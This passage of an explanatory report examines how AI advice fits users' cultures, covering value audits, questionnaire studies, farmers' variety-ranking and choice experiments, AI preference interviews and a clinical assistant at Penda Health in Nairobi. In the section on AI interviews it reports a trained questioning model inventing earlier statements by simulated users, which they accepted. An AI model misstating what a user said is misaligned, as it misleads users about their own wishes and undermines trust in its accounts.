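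The way the dilemmas are written may also lead to individualist answers. Several narrators state a personal wish and then list the people who oppose it, so a chatbot that takes the wish seriously will look individualist. Jeripity Venkata nevertheless describes the dilemmas as even-handed. In other cases, the advice hardly fits the individualist label. One narrator has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, so advising treatment is ordinary medical sense. Reporting a relative to protect strangers serves a wider community, even if it hurts the family.

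The best evidence that a user's country matters comes from pairs of prompts in the same language that differed only in whether they named the country. Naming it lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. Scores fell for seven of the nine countries, most for Mexico (4.05 to 3.52), and rose for Brazil and, very slightly, for Germany. The scoring models received the user's country in both versions, so that information alone cannot explain the change.

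Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The scoring models were given the user's nationality, so a stereotype of Indians as collectivist might have affected how they scored advice for Indians, especially since they were given the answer but not the dilemma. The Nigerian prompts allow a rough check. They were in English, so the version that named no country was identical to the American one, but the scoring models were given a different nationality for each. The average score was 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, which suggests that the label made little difference, at least for Nigeria.

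Language has a weaker effect. When the prompt named the country, Claude's answers scored 0.14 lower in the local language than in English, Gemini's scored 0.14 higher, and GPT-5.4's did not clearly differ. Machine translation could have changed the tone of the prompts, and with three models tested, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Studies that give models the same questionnaires as people avoid the problem of mismatched scales. In December 2025, Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed for comparing national cultures. It yields six scores, including one for individualism and one for acceptance of hierarchy. They measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the differences:

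distance = sum of the six differences between the model's scores and the country's scores, ignoring plus and minus signs

With no country specified, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Luther and Brown then told the models to answer as people from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Seven models moved closer to the requested countries overall. The models' combined distance from India fell by 22 per cent, but their distance from Iran rose by almost 4 per cent and their distance from France by 14 per cent. When answering as people from France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

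A companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), compared naming a country with writing in its language, testing six models on the United States and China. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' combined distance from China by 15 per cent. Asking in English for answers from a Chinese perspective reduced it by 30 per cent, and doing both reduced it by only about 22 per cent. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States in every version.

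Both studies support the audit's finding that naming a country usually changes the answer. They also show that writing in a user's own language does not guarantee a match with local values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, similarly found that the model they tested answered civic and moral questions differently in different languages, but that the variation did not preserve the real differences between countries.

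### How stable the answers are

A model's answers to a values questionnaire can change for reasons unrelated to culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) questions three common assumptions: that a model's cultural leanings do not depend on how the test is designed, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

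Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They asked 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of values. One axis of the map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

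A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent). Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by about one point on a ten-point scale.

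This instability matters most for claims about a particular model or a small difference between models. The general lean toward self-expression persisted. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. But the questions were all in English, and most of the models were small.

Which culture the models lean towards also depends on the subject. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people from an earlier study of how European Americans and Latin Americans express emotion. The Latin Americans expressed emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, more than those that set a person apart, such as pride and anger. The European Americans did the reverse. All six models favoured the connecting emotions for both groups, so they misrepresented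 European Americans, the group that should be best represented in their training data. The models matched Latin Americans better when prompted in English than in Spanish.

One table in the paper classes anger as a connecting emotion and guilt as a separating one, while the text does the opposite, so the results for negative emotions need checking. But the finding for positive emotions also conflicts with the idea that a chatbot simply talks like an individualistic American. Real people's answers also varied much more than the answers the models gave as a member of either group.

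### From general values to actual situations

Questionnaires have a more basic limitation if people's general values do not predict what they want in a particular situation. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires, then picked realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each and wrote how they would respond.

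People's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a situation about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model may have made mistakes when it translated people's descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also changed with the subject. Participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction (choosing one's own path) when the subject was law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in personal life choices. A chatbot that assumed East Asian users wanted to conform would therefore often be wrong when they asked for advice about their personal lives.

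Yao and colleagues also found that demographic groups within a country differed almost as much as countries did (0.31 compared with 0.35 on the same measure). They asked people about their own values and, separately, about what their community expects, and the answers did not fully match. When language models imitated people from a country, their answers were usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they personally wanted. A model told to answer "as people in this country would" may therefore reproduce a public norm that many of those people privately reject.

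### What suggestions did to people's writing

The research above measures what models produce, whereas *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) measured an effect on people. In the experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Roughly half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

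The AI's suggestions were Western by default. They often began with pizza or sushi for food and with Christmas for festivals. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19 per cent. The AI wrote about half of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent of the text in the Americans' essays.

Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they saw AI suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues report that the suggestions affected both style and content, and that some participants described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Because the study randomly assigned who saw the suggestions, it is better evidence of influence than any comparison between a chatbot's answers and survey responses.

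The evidence that Indians benefited less is weaker. Suggestions cut the time per task by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, and the time saved did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues base their claim of smaller gains on words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions. That figure also depends on how fast people write without help, and the Indians were slower to begin with. The finding that Indians had to edit suggestions in more tasks (63.5 per cent compared with 59.4) is also doubtful, because it appears significant only when 100 computer-generated resamples of each group's tasks are treated as independent data. Judging by the resamples, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

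An essay about food has much lower stakes than a decision about marriage, and nobody checked afterwards whether the participants' preferences had changed. But the experiment shows how a default can influence what people write without persuading them, since they only have to accept a suggested phrase. In an early check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian, so writers could change the default with a few words of context, much as naming a country changed the advice in the audit.

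### Whose objective counts

The newly married woman in the audit spent years building her career, but her husband and both families expect her to stop. She writes, "I do not want to give up my career." An adviser could try to serve her stated wish, her family's wishes, or her country's values. The audit uses her country's values as the standard, so advice that supports her wish counts as biased if her country is collectivist on average.

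But the loss from bad advice depends on the user's own objective, and a national average is at best a guess about that objective when the user hasn't stated it. Suppose that in some country 70 of every 100 women in her position would rather leave work and 30 would rather stay. An adviser who knew only her country would do best to assume that she wants to leave. Now suppose that 27 of the 30 who want to stay would say that they do not want to give up their career, and so would 7 of the 70 who would rather leave, perhaps because they feel torn. Of the 34 women who say this, 27, or about four in five, want to stay. An adviser who heard her say it would therefore do best to assume that she wants to stay, even though most women in her position in that country would rather leave.

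The average is also an odd guide to this question because half of the people in it are men, who would not be giving up their own careers. A chatbot that fitted its advice to the average would tell her to stop working, as people around her already do, and she may have turned to it because they all agreed with one another.

There is still a serious case for giving weight to family and community. She may care about her marriage as much as her career and mention only the career because it is under threat. Other people can also have claims. The student's parents went into debt for the degree, and the children of an unhappy couple have to live with whatever their parents decide. A chatbot is given only one side of each story. If it treats every obligation as pressure to resist, it imposes an objective just as much as a chatbot that urges duty.

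But these are reasons to consider this family rather than the country. Her husband may be more traditional than most of his neighbours, or willing to compromise if she suggests part-time work. Her parents may privately be proud of her job. She can probably tell whether any of this is true, which a national survey cannot show.

Local norms do matter, because they affect how her in-laws will react, whether she could support herself if the marriage failed, and which relative could raise the subject without causing offence. An adviser can use these facts to help her keep her career without assuming that her goal is to follow the norms. Workplace email is a simpler example. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate American employees' emails into Japanese and asked 50 native speakers to rate the results. Prompts with information about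 the Japanese recipient or Japanese business etiquette could improve the tone without changing what the sender was asking for, such as a later deadline.

This distinction also helps in judging the shift that the audit found when users named their country. Less individualist advice for a Nigerian wife is a good use of that information if it takes account of what her family might do, but not if it replaces her stated wish with a stereotype that Nigerian women care less about their careers. Both kinds of advice could get the same score for individualism. OpenAI's new default of following relevant social norms could lead to the same stereotyping if a model treats a norm as evidence of what the user wants.

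A third approach is to present several views. *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports that models choosing between culturally different but legitimate answers tended to favour those typical of Nordic and Germanic countries. It recommends that models offer several options, explain the trade-offs and label the values behind each one, so that users can decide for themselves. A chatbot might suggest that the wife could protect her career even if this causes conflict, seek a compromise on hours, or put harmony first for a year and then reconsider. A fair description of the last option would not override her wish, and might help her find out how strong it is.

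An adviser who presents several views is still not neutral, because someone has to choose which options to include and what to call them. "Putting family first" and "giving in to pressure" can describe the same decision. A list also leaves the user with the hardest part, choosing among the options, and the Kenyan business mentor's lists of suggestions seem to have served some owners badly for that reason. When a user has already said what she wants, it would often be more useful to help her pursue it, mention what she might have to give up, and ask whether anything else matters to her as much.

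Not every disagreement deserves equal treatment, either. The family of the person with severe anxiety believes such problems are not real and that a strong person handles them alone. The person may reasonably worry about the family's shame and want to keep the therapy private, and a good adviser would help with that. But whether the illness is real is a question of fact, and presenting the family's belief as one legitimate view among several could keep the person from getting treatment.

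## Learning what farmers want: ranking trials and choice experiments

An adviser can try to find out what a user wants instead of guessing it from a national average. Elicitation means asking people what they want, having them rank or choose between options, or studying what they do. Plant breeders have worked on this for decades, because a variety that performs best on the research station is useless if nobody plants it. One of their methods has revealed official recommendations that did not suit local conditions, but farmers who took part were no more likely to adopt new varieties than those in older kinds of trial.

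### Letting farmers judge the seed

Researchers at CGIAR began involving farmers in developing new technology in the late 1970s. *The tricot approach* (De Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of this work in breeding. In participatory plant breeding, farmers help select plants from the start. In participatory variety selection, they choose among nearly finished varieties, often by visiting a trial as a group.

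Group visits had serious weaknesses. In one case that de Sousa and colleagues describe, farmers saw the shared trial only a few times and judged it mainly by how the crops looked on the final field day. The seed often performed differently when they planted it at home, and few adopted it. Women and younger people were also reluctant to contradict senior men in front of the group.

The tricot method (short for "triadic comparison of technology options"), which researchers first tried in 2011, moves the trial to each farmer's own land. Each farmer receives seed of three varieties, drawn at random from a larger set, with their names hidden. The farmer grows them side by side and reports which did best and worst, overall and on traits such as yield and drought tolerance. An illustrated booklet lets people who cannot read take part, and all the farmers learn the variety names at the end.

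Hiding the varieties' names stops farmers from favouring one they have heard of. Ranking also leaves less room for politeness than a satisfaction survey, because a farmer who would call all three varieties excellent still has to put one last.

### Combining the rankings

No farmer compares more than a few varieties, so researchers need a way to combine thousands of small rankings. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each variety a positive number called its worth. If varieties A, B and C have worths a, b and c, the probability that a farmer ranks them in that order is:

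P(A over B over C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)

The first fraction is the chance that A comes first of the three, and the second is the chance that B then beats C. Suppose the worths of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 2. A comes first half the time and B beats C three times in five, so the probability of this order is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The reverse order has a probability of 2/10 × 3/8 = 0.075.

In a real trial, a computer estimates the unknown worths from the farmers' rankings by finding the values that make those rankings most probable. If one farmer ranks A, B and C and another ranks C, D and E, their rankings also help to compare A with E, because both farmers grew C.

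With only two options, the formula simplifies to a/(a + b), known as the Bradley–Terry model. AI developers often use it to fit reward models to people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

Either model can mislead if it pools people who want different things. Suppose 100 valley farmers all rank three varieties A, C, B, and 100 hill farmers all rank them B, C, A. Fitted to all 200 rankings, the Plackett–Luce model gives C a worth of 0.41 and A and B 0.29 each. It therefore predicts that farmers will most often rank C first, although none did, and a breeder who released only C would give every farmer their second choice.

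Splitting the same rankings into pairs hides the disagreement. Each variety beats each of the others half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same worth, as if the farmers had no preferences. A reward model could fail in the same way with two groups of users who have opposite tastes, if its data doesn't show who belongs to which group.

Analysing the valley and the hills separately solves the problem, because A clearly ranks first in one and B in the other. Researchers can look for such differences with a Plackett–Luce tree, which splits the farms into groups where the rankings change markedly with a recorded characteristic, such as temperature. The method cannot find splits that depend on a characteristic nobody recorded.

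The farmer's sex is one characteristic worth recording. De Sousa and colleagues cite a survey in Zimbabwe in which women preferred early-maturing maize more strongly than men did. If most of the farmers in a trial are men, a pooled ranking could place early maize lower than women would. *Gender mainstreaming in sweetpotato breeding and dissemination in Ghana and Malawi* recommends tricot partly because it allows separate rankings for men and women, but notes that neither country's national breeding programme uses it routinely.

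### Beans, wheat and official advice

*Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science* (van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest published test. Between 2012 and 2016, farmers ranked varieties on 842 plots of beans in Nicaragua, 1,090 of durum wheat in Ethiopia and 10,477 of bread wheat in India. These figures apparently count each farmer's set of varieties as one plot. Each set contained three varieties, or four in Ethiopia.

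In Nicaragua, three heat-tolerant bean varieties did better than the beans farmers already grew when the warmest night of the growing period was above 18.7 °C. In cooler conditions, the farmers' own beans remained competitive. The national catalogue recommended two other varieties for the area, INTA Rojo and INTA Matagalpa, and both did worse than the farmers' own. It listed two of the heat-tolerant varieties, but for warmer places. Whoever drew up the recommendations seems to have assumed that the area had fewer hot nights than it does.

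An international wheat atlas treated the Ethiopian highlands as a single environment and recommended the same three modern varieties throughout. But farmers there ranked varieties differently depending on how cold the nights were. Varieties that did well in the cold came from places nearly 400 metres higher, on average, than those that did badly.

Van Etten and colleagues calculated that the variety they would now recommend should beat the best of those recommended before 58 to 60 per cent of the time in Nicaragua, 59 to 65 per cent in Ethiopia and 51 to 62 per cent in India. This is an improvement, but the older advice would still have been better on roughly two farms in five. On average across the Nicaraguan farms, the best new bean had a worth of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the beans farmers already grew, so the new bean would win about 49 per cent of the time. It has an advantage only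 in warm conditions.

The rankings also leave the adviser with a choice of objective. Van Etten and colleagues scored each variety by its chance of coming first and by its "worst regret", the furthest it could fall behind the best variety under the least favourable conditions:

| Country | Variety | Chance of coming first | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 208279 | 5.9% | 0.062 |
| Ethiopia | Hitosa | 4.9% | 0.035 |
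| India | K 9107 | 7.7% | 0.051 |
| India | HD 2733 | 6.6% | 0.036 |

The chances are small because each variety competes with all the others in its trial. Someone who wants the best average result should plant 208279 or K 9107, and someone who cannot afford a bad year should plant Hitosa or HD 2733. The farmers had said which varieties did best for them that season, but not how much risk they would accept in the next one.

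### Later results

Tricot has since spread to about 150,000 plots and many more crops. CGIAR's maize breeders in eastern and southern Africa expanded from fewer than 50 test farms to more than 800. In Nigeria, 320 farmers tested 18 candidate cowpeas, and the authorities released one of them in 2022, partly based on the results. *Gender-inclusive consumer studies improve cassava breeding in Nigeria* reports that the country's variety release committee is adopting the method.

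A single farmer's ranking is not very reliable, so the method needs many farmers. De Sousa and colleagues suggest about 150 farms for a dozen varieties. In Rwanda, the method still cost 27 per cent less than a conventional trial for the same amount of information, partly because the plots were smaller.

Tricot has not been better than group trials at getting farmers to adopt new seed. Occelli and colleagues, whose study de Sousa and colleagues summarise, returned to farmers in Central America three years after their trials. Of 739 tricot farmers, 20 per cent had since planted and harvested a variety they had tested, compared with 19 per cent of 394 farmers in group trials. Seven of the 19 varieties were not yet on the market, which would have held down both figures. But the similar results could also mean that breeders were giving farmers a better way to choose among varieties they did not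 particularly want.

Breeding programmes and release authorities raise a different objection, that rankings do not show how much a crop yields. Dorado-Betancourt, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* that two farmers can give identical rankings even if one harvests half a tonne more per hectare from every variety. Their method turns rankings into estimates that breeders can analyse much like measured yields. In simulations and in groundnut, maize and sweet potato trials, the results were comparable to those from measurements.

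However, even a perfect ranking cannot show whether the top-ranked option is worth its price. In Busia, a farmer who received every input free might well have ranked the official maize package first, but would have lost money buying it.

### A choice experiment in Nigeria

In a choice experiment, researchers describe imaginary options that differ in several features, which can include price, and ask people to choose between them. From many such choices, they work out how much each feature matters. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues used this method in northern Nigeria while the fertiliser app Nutrient Expert was still in development (*Farmers' preferences for high-input agriculture supported by site-specific extension services*, 2019). They later tested the app in a randomised trial.

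Each of 792 maize farmers saw six cards. Every card offered a choice between two packages of advice and carrying on as before. The packages differed in the fertiliser dose, how to apply it, the type of seed, the expected yield, the cost of seed and fertiliser, and the number of years in five when the harvest would fall below a tonne per hectare.

The analysis is closely related to the Plackett–Luce model. The chance of choosing an option is again its worth divided by the total worth of the options on the card, but here the worth depends on the option's features:

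worth = e^V, where V = the sum of the values of the option's features

The data fitted best with two groups of farmers, who valued the features differently. Sixty-four per cent were willing to invest in a larger harvest, and 36 per cent were more cautious:

| Feature | Value to investing farmers | Value to cautious farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored dose above the current one | 0.25 | −0.16 (unclear) |
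| Tailored dose below the current one | 0.06 (unclear) | 0.58 |
| Improved seed | 0.25 | 0.15 (unclear) |
| Placing fertiliser by each plant, not scattering it | −0.07 (unclear) | −0.35 |
| One more tonne per hectare | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| One more bad year in five | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| 10,000 naira more in costs | 0.03 (weak evidence) | −0.07 (weak evidence) |

Suppose package X has a higher tailored dose and improved seed, and package Y has the current dose and traditional seed. X costs the same as Y and yields a tonne more on average, but brings two more bad years in five. For investing farmers, X's features add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.45 more than Y's, so about 60 per cent of them would choose X. For cautious farmers, X's total is 0.83 lower than Y's, so only about 30 per cent would choose it. An adviser who recommended X to everybody would be going against what most cautious farmers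 want.

The cautious farmers had lower incomes, fewer assets and less access to credit, so a bad year would probably hurt them more. But they averaged 6.6 years of schooling, compared with 4.4 for the investing group. Oyinbo and colleagues concluded that the app should tell farmers about risk and let them switch between cheaper, safer advice and more ambitious advice. Their later trial supports the first suggestion, since profits clearly rose only among farmers who also saw how much maize prices might vary.

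### Who was asked, and what they could choose

Farmers chose to carry on as before in only 3 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence that they would follow tailored advice. The cards showed yields of up to 6 tonnes per hectare to people who were harvesting about 2, and choosing a package cost nothing. The preference for change remained strong after the analysis accounted for these yields, but answers given to please the interviewer would produce the same result. Oyinbo and colleagues tried to prevent this by reading farmers a short script about the importance of choosing truthfully.

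On the cards, most farmers wanted a higher dose, and neither group liked the idea of placing fertiliser by each plant. But in the later trial, farmers followed the app's advice on when and where to apply fertiliser more readily than its advice to use more.

A choice experiment also cannot measure how much farmers value a feature it leaves out. Oyinbo and colleagues began with ten features and, after consulting scientists and groups of farmers, cut them to six to keep the cards simple. They dropped fertiliser quality, among others. The investing farmers then seemed to prefer more expensive packages, which makes little sense on its own. The researchers suspect that these farmers took a high price as a sign of good quality.

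Ranking trials have the same limitation, because farmers can only rank the seed they receive. As de Sousa and colleagues describe, Rutsaert and colleagues avoided this by showing 2,400 farmers in Kenya and Uganda videos of a shopkeeper selling imaginary maize varieties, such as one for chicken feed or one that also provides fodder. Each farmer compared three of eight ideas, and the choices differed between the two countries and between men and women. Breeders could use such results to learn of a demand before spending years on a variety, but only if someone had already thought of the idea.

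It also matters who in the household answers. Every household in the Nigerian choice experiment had a male head. According to Oyinbo and colleagues, men do most of the crop work in the area and women most of the processing. A wife who has to feed the family after a bad harvest might accept less risk than her husband, and the study could not detect such a difference. In Nigeria's cassava trials, by contrast, the person who normally processes the crop judged how well it processed, even if someone else in the household had grown it.

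### Interviews by AI

A chatbot can question its user before giving advice, as a good extension officer would. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about the articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a computer should accept. It then predicted their answers to new cases. For comparison, some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples instead. The interviews were often more informative than either method, and people found them no more tiring. Participants also said the questions raised points they had not thought of.

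The difficulty is choosing which questions to ask. The Nigerian farmers provide an example. Before asking anything, a chatbot could assume a 36 per cent chance that a farmer belongs to the cautious group. Each answer changes that figure by Bayes' rule:

P(cautious given answer) = P(answer given cautious) × P(cautious) / P(answer)

About 10 per cent of cautious farmers had access to credit, compared with 27 per cent of investing ones. The table compares a question about credit with the choice between packages X and Y:

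| Question | Answer | Chance that the farmer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| Do you have access to credit? | Yes | 17% |
| | No | 41% |
| Would you choose X or Y? | X | 22% |
| | Y | 50% |

Four in five farmers would answer no to the question about credit, and that answer barely changes the estimate. Either answer to the choice between packages changes it by 14 percentage points. Asking what the farmer would choose is therefore more useful here than asking about the farmer's circumstances, though neither question is conclusive.

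*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that is built on this principle. It learns from other users' profiles which preferences tend to go together, picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. In tests on medical, mathematical and everyday problems, the answers it produced after five questions matched 80.8 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 68.5 per cent for a much larger model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

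These users were simulated, and their preferences concerned the style of an answer, such as how much detail to give, more than what the advice should achieve. Simulated users can also be a problem. In one test, when they were more talkative, the model trained by trial and error began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Real people may also accept a chatbot's misstatement of what they want, though one hopes less readily.

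CAPE's method of filling the gaps also relies on the unstated assumption that a new user's preferences go together in the same way as earlier users' preferences. If earlier users in one country who wanted detailed answers also tended to want blunt ones, the system will be blunt with a user in another country who asked only for detail. To avoid this, developers would need profiles from the place where the system will be used.

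Asking users what they want can make advice worse if it is done badly. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29 per cent of attempts to find out users' preferences led to answers that suited them less well than a generic answer would have.

AI can also interview people on a scale that was previously impractical. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked everyone the same set of questions, then followed up on their answers. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. An adviser who stopped at the first answer would have helped these people do more work instead of freeing up time for their families.

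People's hopes varied by region. Starting a business with AI's help appealed most in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. Fifteen per cent of participants in East Asia wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and they often linked it to supporting their parents. A chatbot that treated financial independence as a purely individual goal could give them poor advice. But all the participants already used Claude, and Claude sorted their answers into categories, so the results are better used to choose questions to ask than to set defaults for a whole region.

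Every question takes up the user's time. Li and colleagues describe the aim as making a combined cost as small as possible:

total cost = α × the user's effort + β × the gap between the result and what the user wanted

The weights α and β depend on the situation. Five minutes of questions would be reasonable before advising on a large loan but excessive before suggesting what to read. A question is worth asking only if some plausible answer would change the advice. For the farmer in Embu who asked when to plant her beans, one question about which variety she had might be enough.

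### Inferring goals from what people already do

Studying people's existing practices takes up none of their time. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed that a robot could learn what people want from the state in which it finds their surroundings. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have presumably been walking around it, so the robot should avoid it as well, even if nobody has mentioned the vase. They demonstrated the idea in simple simulated worlds. The reasoning is another use of Bayes' rule:

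P(goal given practice) is proportional to P(practice given goal) × P(goal)

On a real farm, the hard part is estimating P(practice given goal), because what farmers do depends on what they know and can afford as well as on what they want. Few farmers in Busia used fertiliser, but more did when researchers offered it just after the harvest, when they had cash, so some of the non-users evidently wanted it. A program that assumed they could buy fertiliser whenever they liked would infer from their low use that most of them did not want it.

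A chatbot that infers preferences from past conversations, as OpenAI's 2026 guidance envisages, could make a similar mistake. Someone who always asks for the cheapest option may be frugal or unable to afford anything else, and these two kinds of people would want different advice after a pay rise.

A practice can also serve a purpose that nobody would name as a goal, as the shared fallows in Bali may have done, but observing the practice at least shows an adviser what to ask about. In Nigeria's cassava trials, farmers suggested growing their usual variety next to the three new ones so they could compare them properly, and the researchers agreed. If farmers rank their usual variety first even though it yields less, the breeder has good reason to ask what other purposes it serves.

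## Catching mismatch early: a clinical assistant in Nairobi and local tests

An adviser that asks people what they want can still be wrong about where they live and what they can get. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has had to correct such assumptions in AI Consult, an AI assistant that comments on clinicians' notes during a visit. Researchers have studied the assistant in nearly 50,000 visits. Clinicians who used it made fewer errors, judging by their notes, but a randomised trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery.

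### The first version

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have three years of academic training and a year's internship. From February 2024 the officers could press a button to send a patient's notes, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and receive comments on the diagnosis and treatment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. Clinicians said that the assistant sometimes recommended medicines not sold in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. It also departed from Kenyan protocols on fluids for dehydration, and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

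Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases from this version and found no harmful advice. In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 cases and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 per cent), including 37 that raised major concerns. In one kind of error, the assistant treated a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

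Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. If 7.8 per cent of answers were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none only about three times in 10,000. The reviewers probably applied different standards, and the larger review covered only the longest of the assistant's four types of answer. Many of the major concerns were also judgement calls. One physician reported 10 of the 37, and in most of them the assistant had failed to correct the clinician's plan rather than proposing something dangerous itself.

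The physicians also judged that 99 per cent of the answers agreed at least mostly with local guidelines. An answer can evidently mostly follow the guidelines and still include a recommendation that could hurt the patient.

### Fitting the assistant to the clinics

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda wrote local information into the prompts rather than training a new model. This information included Kenyan disease patterns, summaries of clinical guidelines and Penda's own protocols. The prompts instruct the model not to count a test as missing if only a larger hospital would do it. They also instruct it to ask for young children's arm measurements, which can reveal malnutrition, and to avoid suspecting tropical diseases too readily.

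The new version checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but need not follow it. In one case, a clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. A red alert flagged this, and the clinician removed the drug.

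Penda took several attempts to decide when the assistant should interrupt clinicians. At first, it checked the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Asking for this information was reasonable, but collecting all of it would have changed the clinicians' routine too much, so Penda made the rule more lenient.

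Fitting advice to local routine can also preserve bad habits. Before Penda introduced an earlier system of automatic reminders, its clinicians followed national guidelines only about 40 per cent of the time, the same as the national average. An assistant that matched their practice would have repeated their mistakes. Penda therefore had to decide, when the assistant's advice differed from local practice, which of the two was wrong.

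### Fewer errors in the notes

For the study by Korom and colleagues, Penda gave the assistant to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The paper reports 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. During the first month, clinicians ignored many of the red alerts. Penda then recruited respected colleagues to promote the assistant, coached clinicians individually and told them how their response to alerts compared with their peers'.

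A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The table covers the period after the first month. The error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
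| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Random assignment and blind rating make this good evidence that the notes improved. It is weaker evidence that care improved as much, because the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, and a clinician who asked the right question but did not record the answer would seem to have made an error. Physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Since they did not know which group a visit came from, their disagreement probably made the benefit harder to detect rather than creating it.

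Patients in the two groups reported similar results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the assistant group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere afterwards (7.9 per cent compared with 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they got the medicine they had hoped for.

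OpenAI, whose model Penda was using, funded the study. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### No clear gain in recovery

A more independent trial followed almost immediately, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

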